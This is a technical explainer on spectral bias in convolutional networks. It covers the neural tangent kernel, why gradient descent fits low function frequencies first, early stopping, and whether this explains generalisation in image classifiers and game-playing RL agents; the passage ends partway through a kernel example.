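# Spectral bias in convolutional networks and the generalisation of learned policies

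## What does it mean to say that convolutional networks prefer low frequencies?

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). A second group called it the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), and both names are still in use.

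The tendency attracted attention because it might explain why large networks work well on data they were not trained on. A large network can have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, enough to fit even random labels perfectly, yet networks trained on real photographs usually classify new photographs well. Many settings of those numbers fit the training data, and it is not obvious why training finds ones that also work on new data. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) calls spectral bias "one possible explanation".

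Convolutional networks are designed for image inputs and are common in image classifiers and in agents that learn to play games from the screen. The hypothesis is that spectral bias implicitly constrains these networks, and that this constraint is why they work on images that weren't in the training data. "Prefer" is shorthand for the order in which training fits frequencies, low before high, and possibly also for where training ends up.

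### What a convolutional layer computes

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input through a weight of its own. For an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels and a layer with as many outputs, that makes $10^{12}$ weights. A convolutional layer uses the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image:

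$$H_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a}\sum_{b} V_{a,b}\, X_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

Here $X$ is the image, $V$ the filter, $u$ a constant and $H$ the output at row $i$ and column $j$. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives this formula from the single requirement that shifting the input should only shift the output. Sharing the weights reduces their number from $10^{12}$ to about four million, even if the filter can span the whole image. Restricting the filter to 3 by 3 pixels leaves nine weights, plus the constant.

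A 3 by 3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right responds to vertical edges wherever they are in a picture. Its weighted sum is 0 over a patch of even grey and 3 over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that sliding the filter across the picture is still a linear operation, but with a heavily restricted set of weights. A convolutional layer can therefore compute only a small subset of what a fully connected layer can. A nonlinear activation function follows each layer. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

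Stacking layers enlarges the area of the input that each output value depends on. Two 3 by 3 filters in succession cover a 5 by 5 area. Many networks also use pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. Four values of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.9 under max pooling and 0.4 under average pooling. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), pooling can make a network robust to small local deformations of the input. If the last layer averages over the entire image, the output stays the same when the picture shifts (apart from effects at the border), whereas convolution alone produces an output that shifts along with the picture.

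### Gradient descent and sums of waves

Gradient descent sets the weights in small steps. Each step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$, and the only training example has $x = 1$ and target 3. If the loss is $(w-3)^2$, the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, then the weight goes 0, 0.6, 1.08, 1.46 and so on, and the remaining error shrinks by a fifth at each step.

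A network with millions of weights has many sorts of error at once, and nothing guarantees that they shrink at the same rate. To say which ones shrink fast, one needs a way of dividing a function into parts. Fourier decomposition does this by writing the function as a sum of sine waves. A square wave that jumps between −1 and 1, for instance, equals

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots\right)$$

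When a function is written as a sum of waves, the slowest wave gives its rough shape and the faster ones sharpen the corners. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, illustrate spectral bias with the target $\sin x + \sin 2x$. Early in training, the network's output resembles $\sin x$ alone, and $\sin 2x$ appears later.

### Function frequency and image frequency

With images, the word "frequency" has two meanings, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

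Spectral bias concerns function frequency, which is how rapidly a network's output changes as its input moves through the space of possible images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is one point in a space with 3,072 axes, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the network assigns an output to every point in that space. Image frequency is how rapidly brightness or colour changes across the pixels of a single image. An evenly grey picture contains only frequency zero, while sharp edges and fine texture contribute high frequencies. Either kind of frequency can be high while the other is low.

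For the first, let $X_{ij}$ be the brightness, between 0 and 1, of each pixel in a grey image with $N$ pixels and an even number of rows and columns. Compare the image with a checkerboard:

$$g(X) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} (-1)^{i+j} X_{ij}$$

This score is a low-frequency function of the image. It is linear, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight path from one image to another. Altering every pixel by at most 0.01 alters the score by at most 0.01. But the score depends only on the finest pattern that pixels can carry, a checkerboard. *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains that image frequency cannot exceed half a cycle per pixel, because the shortest wave needs two pixels. A checkerboard has exactly this maximum frequency both horizontally and vertically.

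For the second example, take the mean brightness $m(X)$ and compute

$$h(X) = \sin\big(50\, m(X)\big)$$

$h$ depends only on the image's overall brightness, which is its zero-frequency component. But $h$ goes through almost eight full cycles as the image goes from black to white. Brightening every pixel by 0.063, or about 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, flips the sign of $h$.

Smoothing the picture, by replacing each 2 by 2 block with its average, reduces $g$ to zero but leaves $h$ unchanged. Smoothing the function instead, by averaging its output over versions of the original picture that are slightly brighter and slightly darker overall, flattens $h$ but leaves $g$ unchanged.

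Fridovich-Keil and colleagues combined both kinds of frequency in one formula when they needed test signals for convolutional classifiers. Their signal was a rescaled version of $\sin(2\pi f \langle X, V\rangle)$, where $V$ is a fixed pattern with the same shape as the image $X$, and $\langle X, V\rangle$ measures how strongly $X$ contains that pattern. $V$ sets the image frequency and $f$ sets the function frequency. A flat $V$ with a large $f$ gives the brightness example, while a checkerboard $V$ with a small $f$ gives nearly the checkerboard score, since a slow sine wave is close to a straight line near zero.

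Images that look alike to a person can be far apart in input space, which is where a function's frequency is measured. For example, a perfect black-and-white checkerboard scores ½ on $g$, while the same checkerboard shifted sideways by one pixel scores −½. The shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the two images are as far apart in input space as two images can be. This is why $g$ can give them such different scores even though it varies slowly.

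The literature does not consistently distinguish image frequency from function frequency. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) sorts studies of convolutional networks into these two kinds, then applies the name "frequency principle" to both. Xu and colleagues restrict it to function frequency. So do Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022) in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels*, who warn that they do not mean the spectrum of individual images. The stricter usage is safer because a classifier that ignores fine texture, which is a matter of image frequency, may still have an output that varies either slowly or rapidly with the coarse shapes it does use.

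### Implicit regularisation and the generalisation gap

Regularisation means restraining a learned function so that it does not fit every chance detail of the training data. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, such as one that grows with the size of the weights. Implicit regularisation comes from the architecture, the initial weights or the training procedure, without an added penalty.

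Suppose the training inputs and their targets are both 0, 1, 2 and 3. The line $f(x) = x$ fits them exactly. So does $f(x) = x + \sin(\pi x)$, because the added wave is zero at every whole number. The two functions have the same training loss, but at $x = 0.5$ the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 1.5. If a training procedure reliably produces the line, it has regularised implicitly. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) compares spectral bias to an explicit penalty favouring smooth functions. The comparison is suggestive, though in 2021 Fridovich-Keil and colleagues still considered the precise nature and practical importance of implicit regularisers unclear.

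Testing a network on new data shows whether any restraint has helped. The generalisation gap is performance on training data minus performance on unseen data. One of the convolutional networks that Xu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 98% accuracy on its training images and 72% on test images, a gap of 26 points. They also observed that this network learned low function frequencies first. So learning in that order does not close the gap by itself, though the gap might have been wider without it.

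A classifier that guesses at random has a generalisation gap of zero, because it does equally badly on training and test data. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends using the gap only alongside test performance.

### Policies, critics and unseen levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which is a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Its policy is the function that maps the observation to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Convolutional layers, together called the convolutional encoder, turn the picture into features that the rest of the network uses. The agent gets a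 reward only for collecting a coin at the far end of the level, and touching an obstacle kills the character.

Even a perfect player needs 50 to 500 steps to reach the coin, so the reward is little help in judging any single move. Many algorithms therefore also train a value function, which predicts the total future reward from the current situation. Later rewards usually count for slightly less; in CoinRun, each step of delay multiplies them by 0.999. The network that learns the value function is called the critic. When the outcome is better than the critic predicted, training makes the action just taken more likely.

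In temporal-difference learning, the critic's training targets depend on its own predictions, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose the critic predicts 0.50 for the current screen and 0.60 for the next one, with no reward in between. The target for the current screen is $0 + 0.999 \times 0.60$, or about 0.599, and gradient descent moves the 0.50 towards that. Unlike the fixed labels on photographs, this target moves whenever the critic changes.

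Kirk and colleagues complain that much research in this field has tested agents on exactly the environment they trained in. The game CoinRun generates each level from a number, so Cobbe and colleagues could train agents on a fixed set of levels and test them on others with no further learning. After training on 500 levels, an agent with a three-layer convolutional network scored 97.85 out of 100 on those levels and 70.54 on unseen ones, a gap of about 27 points. A deeper convolutional network scored 99.16 and 80.25, a gap of about 19 points. Cobbe and colleagues measured neither function frequency nor image frequency, so their results establish the size of the gaps but don't favour any explanation of them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that in some games of Procgen, a later suite with generated levels, the gap is small only because agents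 play badly on old and new levels alike.

"Unseen" also covers different situations. A new CoinRun level has a new layout. The Distracting Control Suite, another benchmark that Kirk and colleagues describe, keeps the task but changes colours or the camera angle. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses settings in which only the reward or only the physics changes. In those settings, the same picture may require a different action, which a function from pictures to actions can't supply, however smooth it is.

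### The hypothesis as four premises

The claim that spectral bias explains generalisation in convolutional networks is a chain:

1. Convolutional networks trained by gradient descent fit the low function frequencies of their target first.
2. Training therefore restrains high function frequencies in the finished network, either because it stops before fitting them or because of which function it picks among those that fit the data.
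3. The restrained function is closer to the true one on unseen inputs.
4. The same holds for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Each premise can fail while the others stand.

The order in which a network learns frequencies depends on its activation function and on whether it is convolutional. Geifman and colleagues analysed idealised, extremely wide convolutional networks and concluded that they favour low function frequencies, but learn high ones much faster than fully connected networks do when the rapid variation involves only a few pixels.

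A network that learns high frequencies late can still learn them. Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the targets of a fully connected network that was learning to tell two handwritten digits apart. The network fitted the true pattern first and the noise later, and its error on held-out digits fell and then rose. In that experiment, learning the noise late helped on held-out digits only if training stopped near the point of lowest error.

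Even a procedure that always avoids high frequencies can give the wrong answer. If the true function in the example with four points is $x + \sin(\pi x)$, a procedure that picks the straight line is wrong everywhere except at whole numbers. Xu and colleagues give a harder case, the parity function, which is the product of ten inputs that are each 1 or −1. Flipping any single input flips the result, so the function varies about as rapidly as a function of these inputs can. They trained a fully connected network on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and the function it learned was wrong at almost all frequencies. Kirk and colleagues make the general point that improving an agent's generalisation in some settings could harm it in others.

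Extending the argument to reinforcement learning carries its own risks. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) describes temporal-difference targets as noisy, moving estimates that a flexible network can overfit. Its experiments used polynomial features on simple control tasks, with no images or convolution. On a pole-balancing task, features limited to low function frequencies did well, and adding higher ones made performance collapse. On a harder task, the low-frequency version was not expressive enough. Restricting the critic to low frequencies might therefore filter out noise, but it might also exclude part of the function the critic needs to learn. Policies add another difficulty because the right action can change abruptly, as when a game character should keep running until it is one step from a pit and then jump.

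Good performance on new levels would not establish the chain either. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) modified a standard convolutional encoder for game-playing agents to average each final feature map into a single number instead of passing on every position separately. This improved generalisation on Procgen, most of all in games where the view does not follow the character. The paper's tentative explanation, which does not involve function frequency, is that the network became less sensitive to where things are on the screen.

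## Why does gradient descent fit low-frequency functions first?

Gradient descent fits low-frequency functions first because of how the network's outputs depend on its weights, rather than because of anything built into gradient descent itself. The outputs on two similar inputs depend on the weights in nearly the same way, so a step that corrects one output also moves the other in the same direction. An error that the two inputs share therefore disappears quickly, while an error with opposite signs on the two disappears slowly. Researchers saw the effect in experiments in 2018, around the time the mathematics behind this account first appeared.

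### The first experiments

Rahaman and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network, six layers deep and 256 units wide, to fit sums of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15, ..., 50. The training data were 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Every 100 steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided its amplitude at each frequency by the target's, so a ratio of 1 meant the amplitudes matched. The ratios rose towards 1 in order of frequency, lowest first. The order was the same when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so the network did not fit low frequencies first merely because they contributed more to the loss.

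Rahaman and colleagues then moved a trained network's weights a small distance in a random direction and measured the amplitudes again, averaging over 100 directions. The high frequencies degraded far more than the low ones. They concluded that a network needs finely tuned weights to produce high frequencies, and that such weights fill only a small part of the space of possible weights. This is evidence about where the solutions lie, but it doesn't show how quickly the network learns them.

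A full Fourier transform is impractical for images, which have hundreds or thousands of axes. In the test with noisy digit labels, Rahaman and colleagues therefore made the noise a wave of known frequency, $\beta \sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the image as a list of pixel values, $k$ sets the function frequency and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. They measured the error on held-out digits against the clean targets. With low-frequency noise, a larger $\beta$ raised even the lowest error reached during training. With high-frequency noise, it had little effect on the lowest error, which came before the network had fitted the noise. In a follow-up, they split the output into components that resemble sine waves and found that the network reached this point at around step 200.

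*Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* reports the same low-to-high order on targets such as $\sin x + 2\sin 3x + 3\sin 5x$, rounded to multiples of 2. For images, the paper tracked function frequencies only along the direction in input space in which the training images vary most. Fully connected and convolutional networks learned the low frequencies first on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

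One direction out of 3,072 is weak evidence, so Xu and colleagues also tested all directions at once. For each image, they averaged the labels of all training images, giving less weight to images farther away in input space. This average is the low-frequency part of the target, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. They split the network's output in the same way and compared the errors. On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency error fell much faster in both a small convolutional network and VGG16, a much deeper one. The test sorts frequencies into only two groups, but it measures function frequency in convolutional networks on real photographs, the subject of the hypothesis's first premise.

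Iterative methods don't generally fit low frequencies first. Xu and colleagues also solved Poisson's equation, a standard differential equation, with a fully connected network and with the Jacobi method, a classical technique that improves a solution step by step. The network got the low frequencies right first, whereas the Jacobi method got the high ones right first.

### From a training step to a kernel

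Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output on input $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. Take the loss $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j (f(x_j;\theta)-y_j)^2$ over the training inputs $x_j$ with targets $y_j$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and very small steps moves the weights at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta \sum_j \big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how much the output on $x$ changes when each weight changes a little. By the chain rule, the output on any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set, changes at the rate

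$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\eta \sum_j K(x,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named $K$ the neural tangent kernel. $K$ measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$.

The derivation is exact up to here, but $K$ depends on the weights and therefore changes during training. To get a fixed kernel, one linearises the network around its initial weights $\theta_0$:

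$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This is still a complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in the weights, so its gradients with respect to them stay the same during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks the kernel becomes constant during training as the layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, each hidden unit's activity hardly changes, but there are so many units that together they can change the output a great deal. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) adds that the result holds for training up to a fixed time.

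Now put the errors on the $n$ training inputs into a vector $e$, and the kernel values $K(x_i,x_j)$ into an $n \times n$ matrix $H$. The errors obey $de/dt = -\eta H e$. Because $H$ is symmetric, it has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$. Multiplying $v_i$ by $H$ only rescales it, by the kernel eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. If the initial error is $\sum_i c_i v_i$, then

$$e(t) = \sum_i c_i\, e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\, v_i$$

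Each component of the error shrinks at its own rate, whatever the others do. (With steps of finite size the factor is $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$, which is nearly the same when $\eta\lambda_i$ is small.)

An example with two inputs shows why low-frequency errors shrink faster. Suppose $K(x_1,x_1) = K(x_2,x_2) = 1$ and, because the inputs are similar, $K(x_1,x_2) = 0.9$. The kernel matrix has eigenvector $(1,1)$, an error with the same sign on both inputs, with eigenvalue 1.9, and eigenvector $(1,-1)$, an error with opposite signs, with eigenvalue 0.1. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the same-sign error at 19 times the rate of the opposite-sign error. Along a row of many inputs, a low-frequency error keeps the same sign over long stretches, so the corrections from neighbouring inputs add up, whereas they mostly cancel for a high-frequency error because its sign keeps changing.

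Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits and a fully connected network 10,000 units wide, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest belongs to an almost constant function, so the network learns the average of the targets about 42 times as fast as the next component.

### How fast the eigenvalues fall with frequency

The formula ranks components by eigenvalue, not by frequency. The two rankings can be compared directly if the inputs are spread evenly over a circle or sphere and the network is fully connected, because the kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs and its eigenvectors are waves. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) derives the eigenvalues for a wide two-layer ReLU network. On the circle, they are proportional to $1/k^2$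 for odd frequencies $k$ from 3 upwards, and close to that for even ones. A wave of frequency 15 therefore takes 25 times as long to learn as a wave of frequency 3.

They checked this by training networks on one wave at a time and counting the passes through the data until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. The count grew as $k^{1.94}$ for both a two-layer network and one with five hidden layers, and as $k^{2.11}$ for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections. None of these networks was convolutional. The agreement with the theory is impressive because the deeper networks were only 256 units wide, and the theory covers neither their depth nor their width.

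On an ordinary sphere, the predicted time to learn a function of frequency $k$ grows roughly as $k^3$, and the measured exponents were 2.87 and 3.13 for networks with additive constants in their layers. On a sphere that takes $d$ coordinates to describe, the time grows roughly as $k^d$. If $d$ is 20, doubling an already high frequency multiplies the learning time by about a million. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that each eigenvector direction converges at its own rate, and that slowly varying functions are easier to learn when the data evenly cover a sphere.

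### Signal, noise and stopping time

Suppose the training targets contain two components, a signal with $\lambda = 1$ and noise with $\lambda = 0.01$, and let $\eta = 1$. Starting from an output of zero, the network has fitted a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of each component's amplitude by time $t$.

| Time $t$ | Signal fitted ($\lambda = 1$) | Noise fitted ($\lambda = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
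| 10 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 100 | over 99.999% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.999% | 99.995% |

A network stopped at $t = 10$ has fitted nearly all of the signal and less than a tenth of the noise. If the signal has amplitude 1 and the noise 0.5, the network's output differs from the clean signal by about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a network trained to convergence.

If the noise instead has $\lambda = 1$ and the signal $\lambda = 0.01$, then at $t = 10$ the network has fitted 99.995% of the noise but only 9.5% of the signal, which is severe underfitting. Its distance from the clean signal is about 1.03, slightly worse than the distance of 1 before training. Training to the end is better here because it reduces the distance to 0.5. Whether stopping at $t = 10$ helps therefore depends on whether the signal or the noise varies slowly.

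The benefit of stopping early therefore depends on the assumption that noise has much larger high-frequency components than the signal, which Basri and colleagues say is common in signal processing. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* shows an example constructed this way. A fully connected network learned a rounded sine wave from 300 noisy points. Its test error was lowest at about the time it had captured the main frequency peak, then rose as it fitted the higher-frequency noise.

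Basri and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits after randomly changing half of the labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test digits rose and then fell, as the two-component example predicts. But they did not measure either kind of frequency in this experiment, so the network may have fitted the wrong labels later for another reason.

### What remains at a perfect fit

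Image classifiers often train until they fit their training data almost perfectly. In the linearised network, $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ goes to zero for every component with a positive eigenvalue, so with enough training the network reproduces every training target, including the noise. The order in which it learned the components then has no effect on its outputs for those inputs, so this order regularises the network only if training stops before all the components are fitted.

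A second effect remains even when the network fits the training data exactly, and it influences the function's values between the training points. Among the functions that fit those points exactly, gradient descent on the linearised network reaches the one that requires the smallest change from the initial weights. Every update is a weighted sum of the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$ at the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction that leaves all the training outputs unchanged. Moving in such a direction would take the weights further from their initial values without improving the fit.

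The eigenvalues decide what counts as a small movement. Think now of waves over the whole input space and not just their values at the training points. A wave with eigenvalue $\lambda$ responds to the weights with strength $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so giving it amplitude $a$ takes a weight movement of $a/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Gradient descent therefore ends at the function that fits the data and has the smallest value of

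$$\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the change in the amplitude of component $i$ since initialisation. This is the penalty for which *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* uses the term "$T^{-1}$-norm".

For example, $\cos(0.2\pi x)$ and $\cos(2.2\pi x)$ are equal at every whole number. If the training inputs are whole numbers and the target is $\cos(0.2\pi x)$, any mixture $a\cos(0.2\pi x) + b\cos(2.2\pi x)$ with $a + b = 1$ fits the data exactly. If the slow wave has $\lambda = 1$ and the fast one has $\lambda = 0.01$, minimising $a^2 + 100b^2$ gives $a = 0.990$ and $b = 0.0099$, so the network ends up almost entirely as the slow wave, however long it trains.

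The order of learning and the choice of final function both come from the eigenvalues, but the order can change without changing the final function. A Gauss–Newton method can rescale each update so that all components of the training error shrink at the same rate. If it is applied to the linearised network and takes the smallest such update at each step, it reaches the same final function as gradient descent without learning low frequencies first.

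The function a network learns also depends on the function it starts from. According to the formula that Jacot and colleagues derived for infinite training time, the final function keeps whatever part of the initial function the training points could not correct. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* shows that this can harm generalisation. With small initial weights, a fully connected network fitted its training points and generalised well. With initial weights 100 times as large, its output fluctuated strongly from the start, and it fitted the training points but kept fast fluctuations between them. Networks with ordinary initial weights may already favour simple functions before training, which is a separate source of regularisation.

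The theory also bounds the expected error of the final function. Basri and colleagues applied an existing bound for wide two-layer networks to a target that is a single sine wave of frequency $k$, and found that the bound grows in proportion to $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training points. Doubling the frequency therefore requires four times as much data to keep the same bound. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* cites a similar bound for deep fully connected networks, which also contains the inverse of the kernel. Both are upper bounds, so the actual error may be much smaller.

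### Finite networks and uneven data

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks 500 and 10,000 units wide for 200 steps, the narrower network's kernel grew noticeably, while the wider one's stayed almost fixed. Growth by a constant factor has the same effect as a higher learning rate and doesn't change the order of learning. But a kernel can also change shape as the network learns new features, which changes its eigenvectors. The linearised theory leaves this out, and Basri and colleagues considered the theory's relevance to large practical networks an open question. The derivation above also doesn't cover Adam, the optimiser Rahaman and colleagues used in their sine-wave experiments, which adjusts each weight's step size separately.

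Two other arguments for the low-frequency order do without infinite width:

- Xu and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer and the smooth activation function $\tanh$. When a unit's input weight is small, its output bends only gently, so adjusting it has little effect on high frequencies. They proved that for nearly all sufficiently small input weights, the lower of two unlearned frequencies has the larger gradient.
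- Rahaman and colleagues showed that the high-frequency content of a ReLU network is limited by how steep its output can be. The size of the weights limits the steepness, and weights grow only gradually during training. In their experiments the weight matrices did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies.

*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that the bias also appears under L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which rescale the gradient using estimates of the loss's curvature. This is some evidence that the kernel's learning rates are not the only cause.

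If the inputs are not spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenvectors are generally not sine waves, and "low frequency" only approximately describes the components with large eigenvalues. Rahaman and colleagues placed the training inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. A point at position $z$ along the curve has distance $1 + \frac{1}{2}\sin(2\pi L z)$ from the centre, where $L$ is the number of petals. The more petals the curve had, the more easily a fully connected network learned waves that were fast along the curve, because such waves can vary slowly across the plane. For example, the target $\sin(2\pi L z)$ oscillates $L$ times along the curve, but it equals twice the distance from the centre, minus 2, which varies gently across the plane. Photographs also occupy a small and complicated part of the space of possible images, so a label that changes quickly from one natural photograph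 to the next may still be a fairly slow function of the pixels.

Small design choices can also change this order. Without additive constants in its layers, a two-layer ReLU network on the circle has eigenvalue zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards. Basri and colleagues found that such networks failed to learn $\cos 3\theta$ by gradient descent, although they learned higher even frequencies. Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, describes earlier work in which replacing ReLU with a hat function, which rises to a peak and falls back to zero, weakened the spectral bias. Convolution also changes the kernel and therefore its eigenvalues.

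### When the order fails

Zhai analyses shallow ReLU networks on a sphere and concludes that the frequency principle is "a tendency rather than a rule", because high frequencies can converge faster for some initial conditions and some distributions of the error. This disagrees with earlier work partly because Zhai measures speed by the absolute amount of error removed per unit of time. In the two-component example, suppose the low-frequency component ($\lambda = 1$) has an error of 1 and the high-frequency component ($\lambda = 0.01$) has an error of 200. The high-frequency error falls at a rate of 2 and the low-frequency error at a rate of 1, so the high-frequency component converges faster by Zhai's measure. Relative to its size, however, the low-frequency error still shrinks 100 times as fast. Rahaman and colleagues measured each frequency relative to its amplitude in the target, which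 is why giving the high-frequency waves larger amplitudes did not change their result.

In *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, Wang and Gu (October 2026) studied the conditions under which gradient descent fits low frequencies first. Their models add up fixed functions and train only the coefficients, with no neural network or convolution. When the fixed functions were sine and cosine waves of equal size, gradient descent reduced the error at every frequency by 1% per step. Scaling down the higher-frequency waves restored the low-frequency-first order. In this setting, the preference for low frequencies comes entirely from the choice of fixed functions and how strongly each responds to its coefficient.

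Wang and Gu also distinguish two reasons why a high frequency may be missing from a model's output. The model may be learning it slowly, or it may be unable to represent it. More training helps only in the first case. A model made of a few smooth polynomials can finish training with hardly any of the target's high frequencies. A plot of its progress would look like spectral bias even if the model had quickly learned everything it could represent.

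To compare speed alone, they measured each component's distance from the best value the model could reach. They then proved sufficient conditions for one frequency to be learned before another. For a set of 64 polynomials, the conditions guaranteed that the lower frequency came first in 206 of the 496 pairs they checked. The lower frequency may also come first in the other 290 pairs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. They also tested the order directly on a target containing two waves, one with 19 times the frequency of the other. The error stayed below 10% from step 6 onwards for the low-frequency wave and from step 111 for the high-frequency wave.

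## How does convolution change which functions are learned first?

Convolution changes the order of learning by changing the neural tangent kernel. For inputs on a sphere, a fully connected network's kernel depends only on the overall similarity of two images, whereas a convolutional network's kernel also depends on which parts of them are similar. In this section, "frequency" always means function frequency. Low frequencies still tend to be learned first, but how soon a convolutional network learns a function depends on both how fast the function varies and where in the image it varies.

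### A separate frequency for each pixel

Geifman and colleagues derived eigenvalues for infinitely wide convolutional networks on simplified images. They rescaled each pixel's channel values, such as red, green and blue, to form a vector of length 1, so a pixel with three channels is a point on a sphere. This removes brightness, so dark red and bright red become the same colour. They also assumed that each pixel is equally likely to be any point on the sphere, independently of the other pixels, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values.

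The networks stack convolutional layers with ReLU and end in one of three heads. The first gives an output for each position, which suits tasks such as denoising images. The second combines all positions in a fully connected layer, as older image classifiers did. The third, global average pooling, averages each feature over all positions before computing the output.

Without the averaging, the kernel depends on two images only through the similarities $t_1, \dots, t_d$, where $t_i$ is the dot product of pixel $i$ in one image with pixel $i$ in the other. Its eigenfunctions (eigenvectors that are functions on the whole input space) are therefore products with one factor per pixel. If there are two channels, pixel $i$ is an angle $\theta_i$ and a typical eigenfunction is

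$$\cos(k_1\theta_1)\,\cos(k_2\theta_2)\cdots\cos(k_d\theta_d)$$

With more channels, the factors are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Each eigenfunction thus has a frequency $k_i$ for each pixel $i$, and it does not depend on pixel $i$ when $k_i = 0$.

For $C$ channels, Geifman and colleagues proved that an eigenvalue is at least a constant times

$$\prod_{i:\,k_i>0} k_i^{-(C+2)}$$

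The product includes only the pixels on which the function depends. Learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so the bound limits how long learning can take. For colour images ($C = 3$), a function with frequency 12 in one pixel needs at most about $12^5 \approx 249{,}000$ units of time. For a function with frequency 4 in each of three pixels, the limit is $4^{15}$, or about 1.1 billion. The exponent does not depend on the size of the image or the filter.

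They also computed eigenvalues numerically for four-pixel images, using a related kernel that describes training only the last layer. For the convolutional network, learning time grew as $k^{5.6}$ when the function varied with one pixel, and as $k^{11.5}$ when it had frequency $k$ in all four. For a fully connected network the exponent was about 12 in every case. Doubling the frequency in a single pixel therefore multiplies the learning time by about 50 with convolution and by over 5,000 without it, but convolution hardly helps when the function varies with the whole image. (The published plots list three channels for the convolutional kernel and two for the fully connected one, so the comparison is approximate.)

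Geifman and colleagues trained a finite convolutional network, with 1,000 channels per layer, to fit such products on eight-pixel inputs. The number of training steps grew as the product of the frequencies raised to the power 1.3. This result is weaker support because their bounds allow any power from 1.125 to 4.

### Two adjacent pixels and two distant ones

Two functions can have the same frequencies and still take different amounts of time to learn, because convolution combines neighbouring pixels in an early layer and distant ones only later. A small made-up kernel shows the effect. Take four pixels with two channels each, and filters that cover two pixels without overlapping. Each layer averages the similarities under a filter and applies $f(s) = (s+s^2)/2$:

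$$u = f\!\left(\tfrac{t_1+t_2}{2}\right), \qquad v = f\!\left(\tfrac{t_3+t_4}{2}\right), \qquad K = f\!\left(\tfrac{u+v}{2}\right)$$

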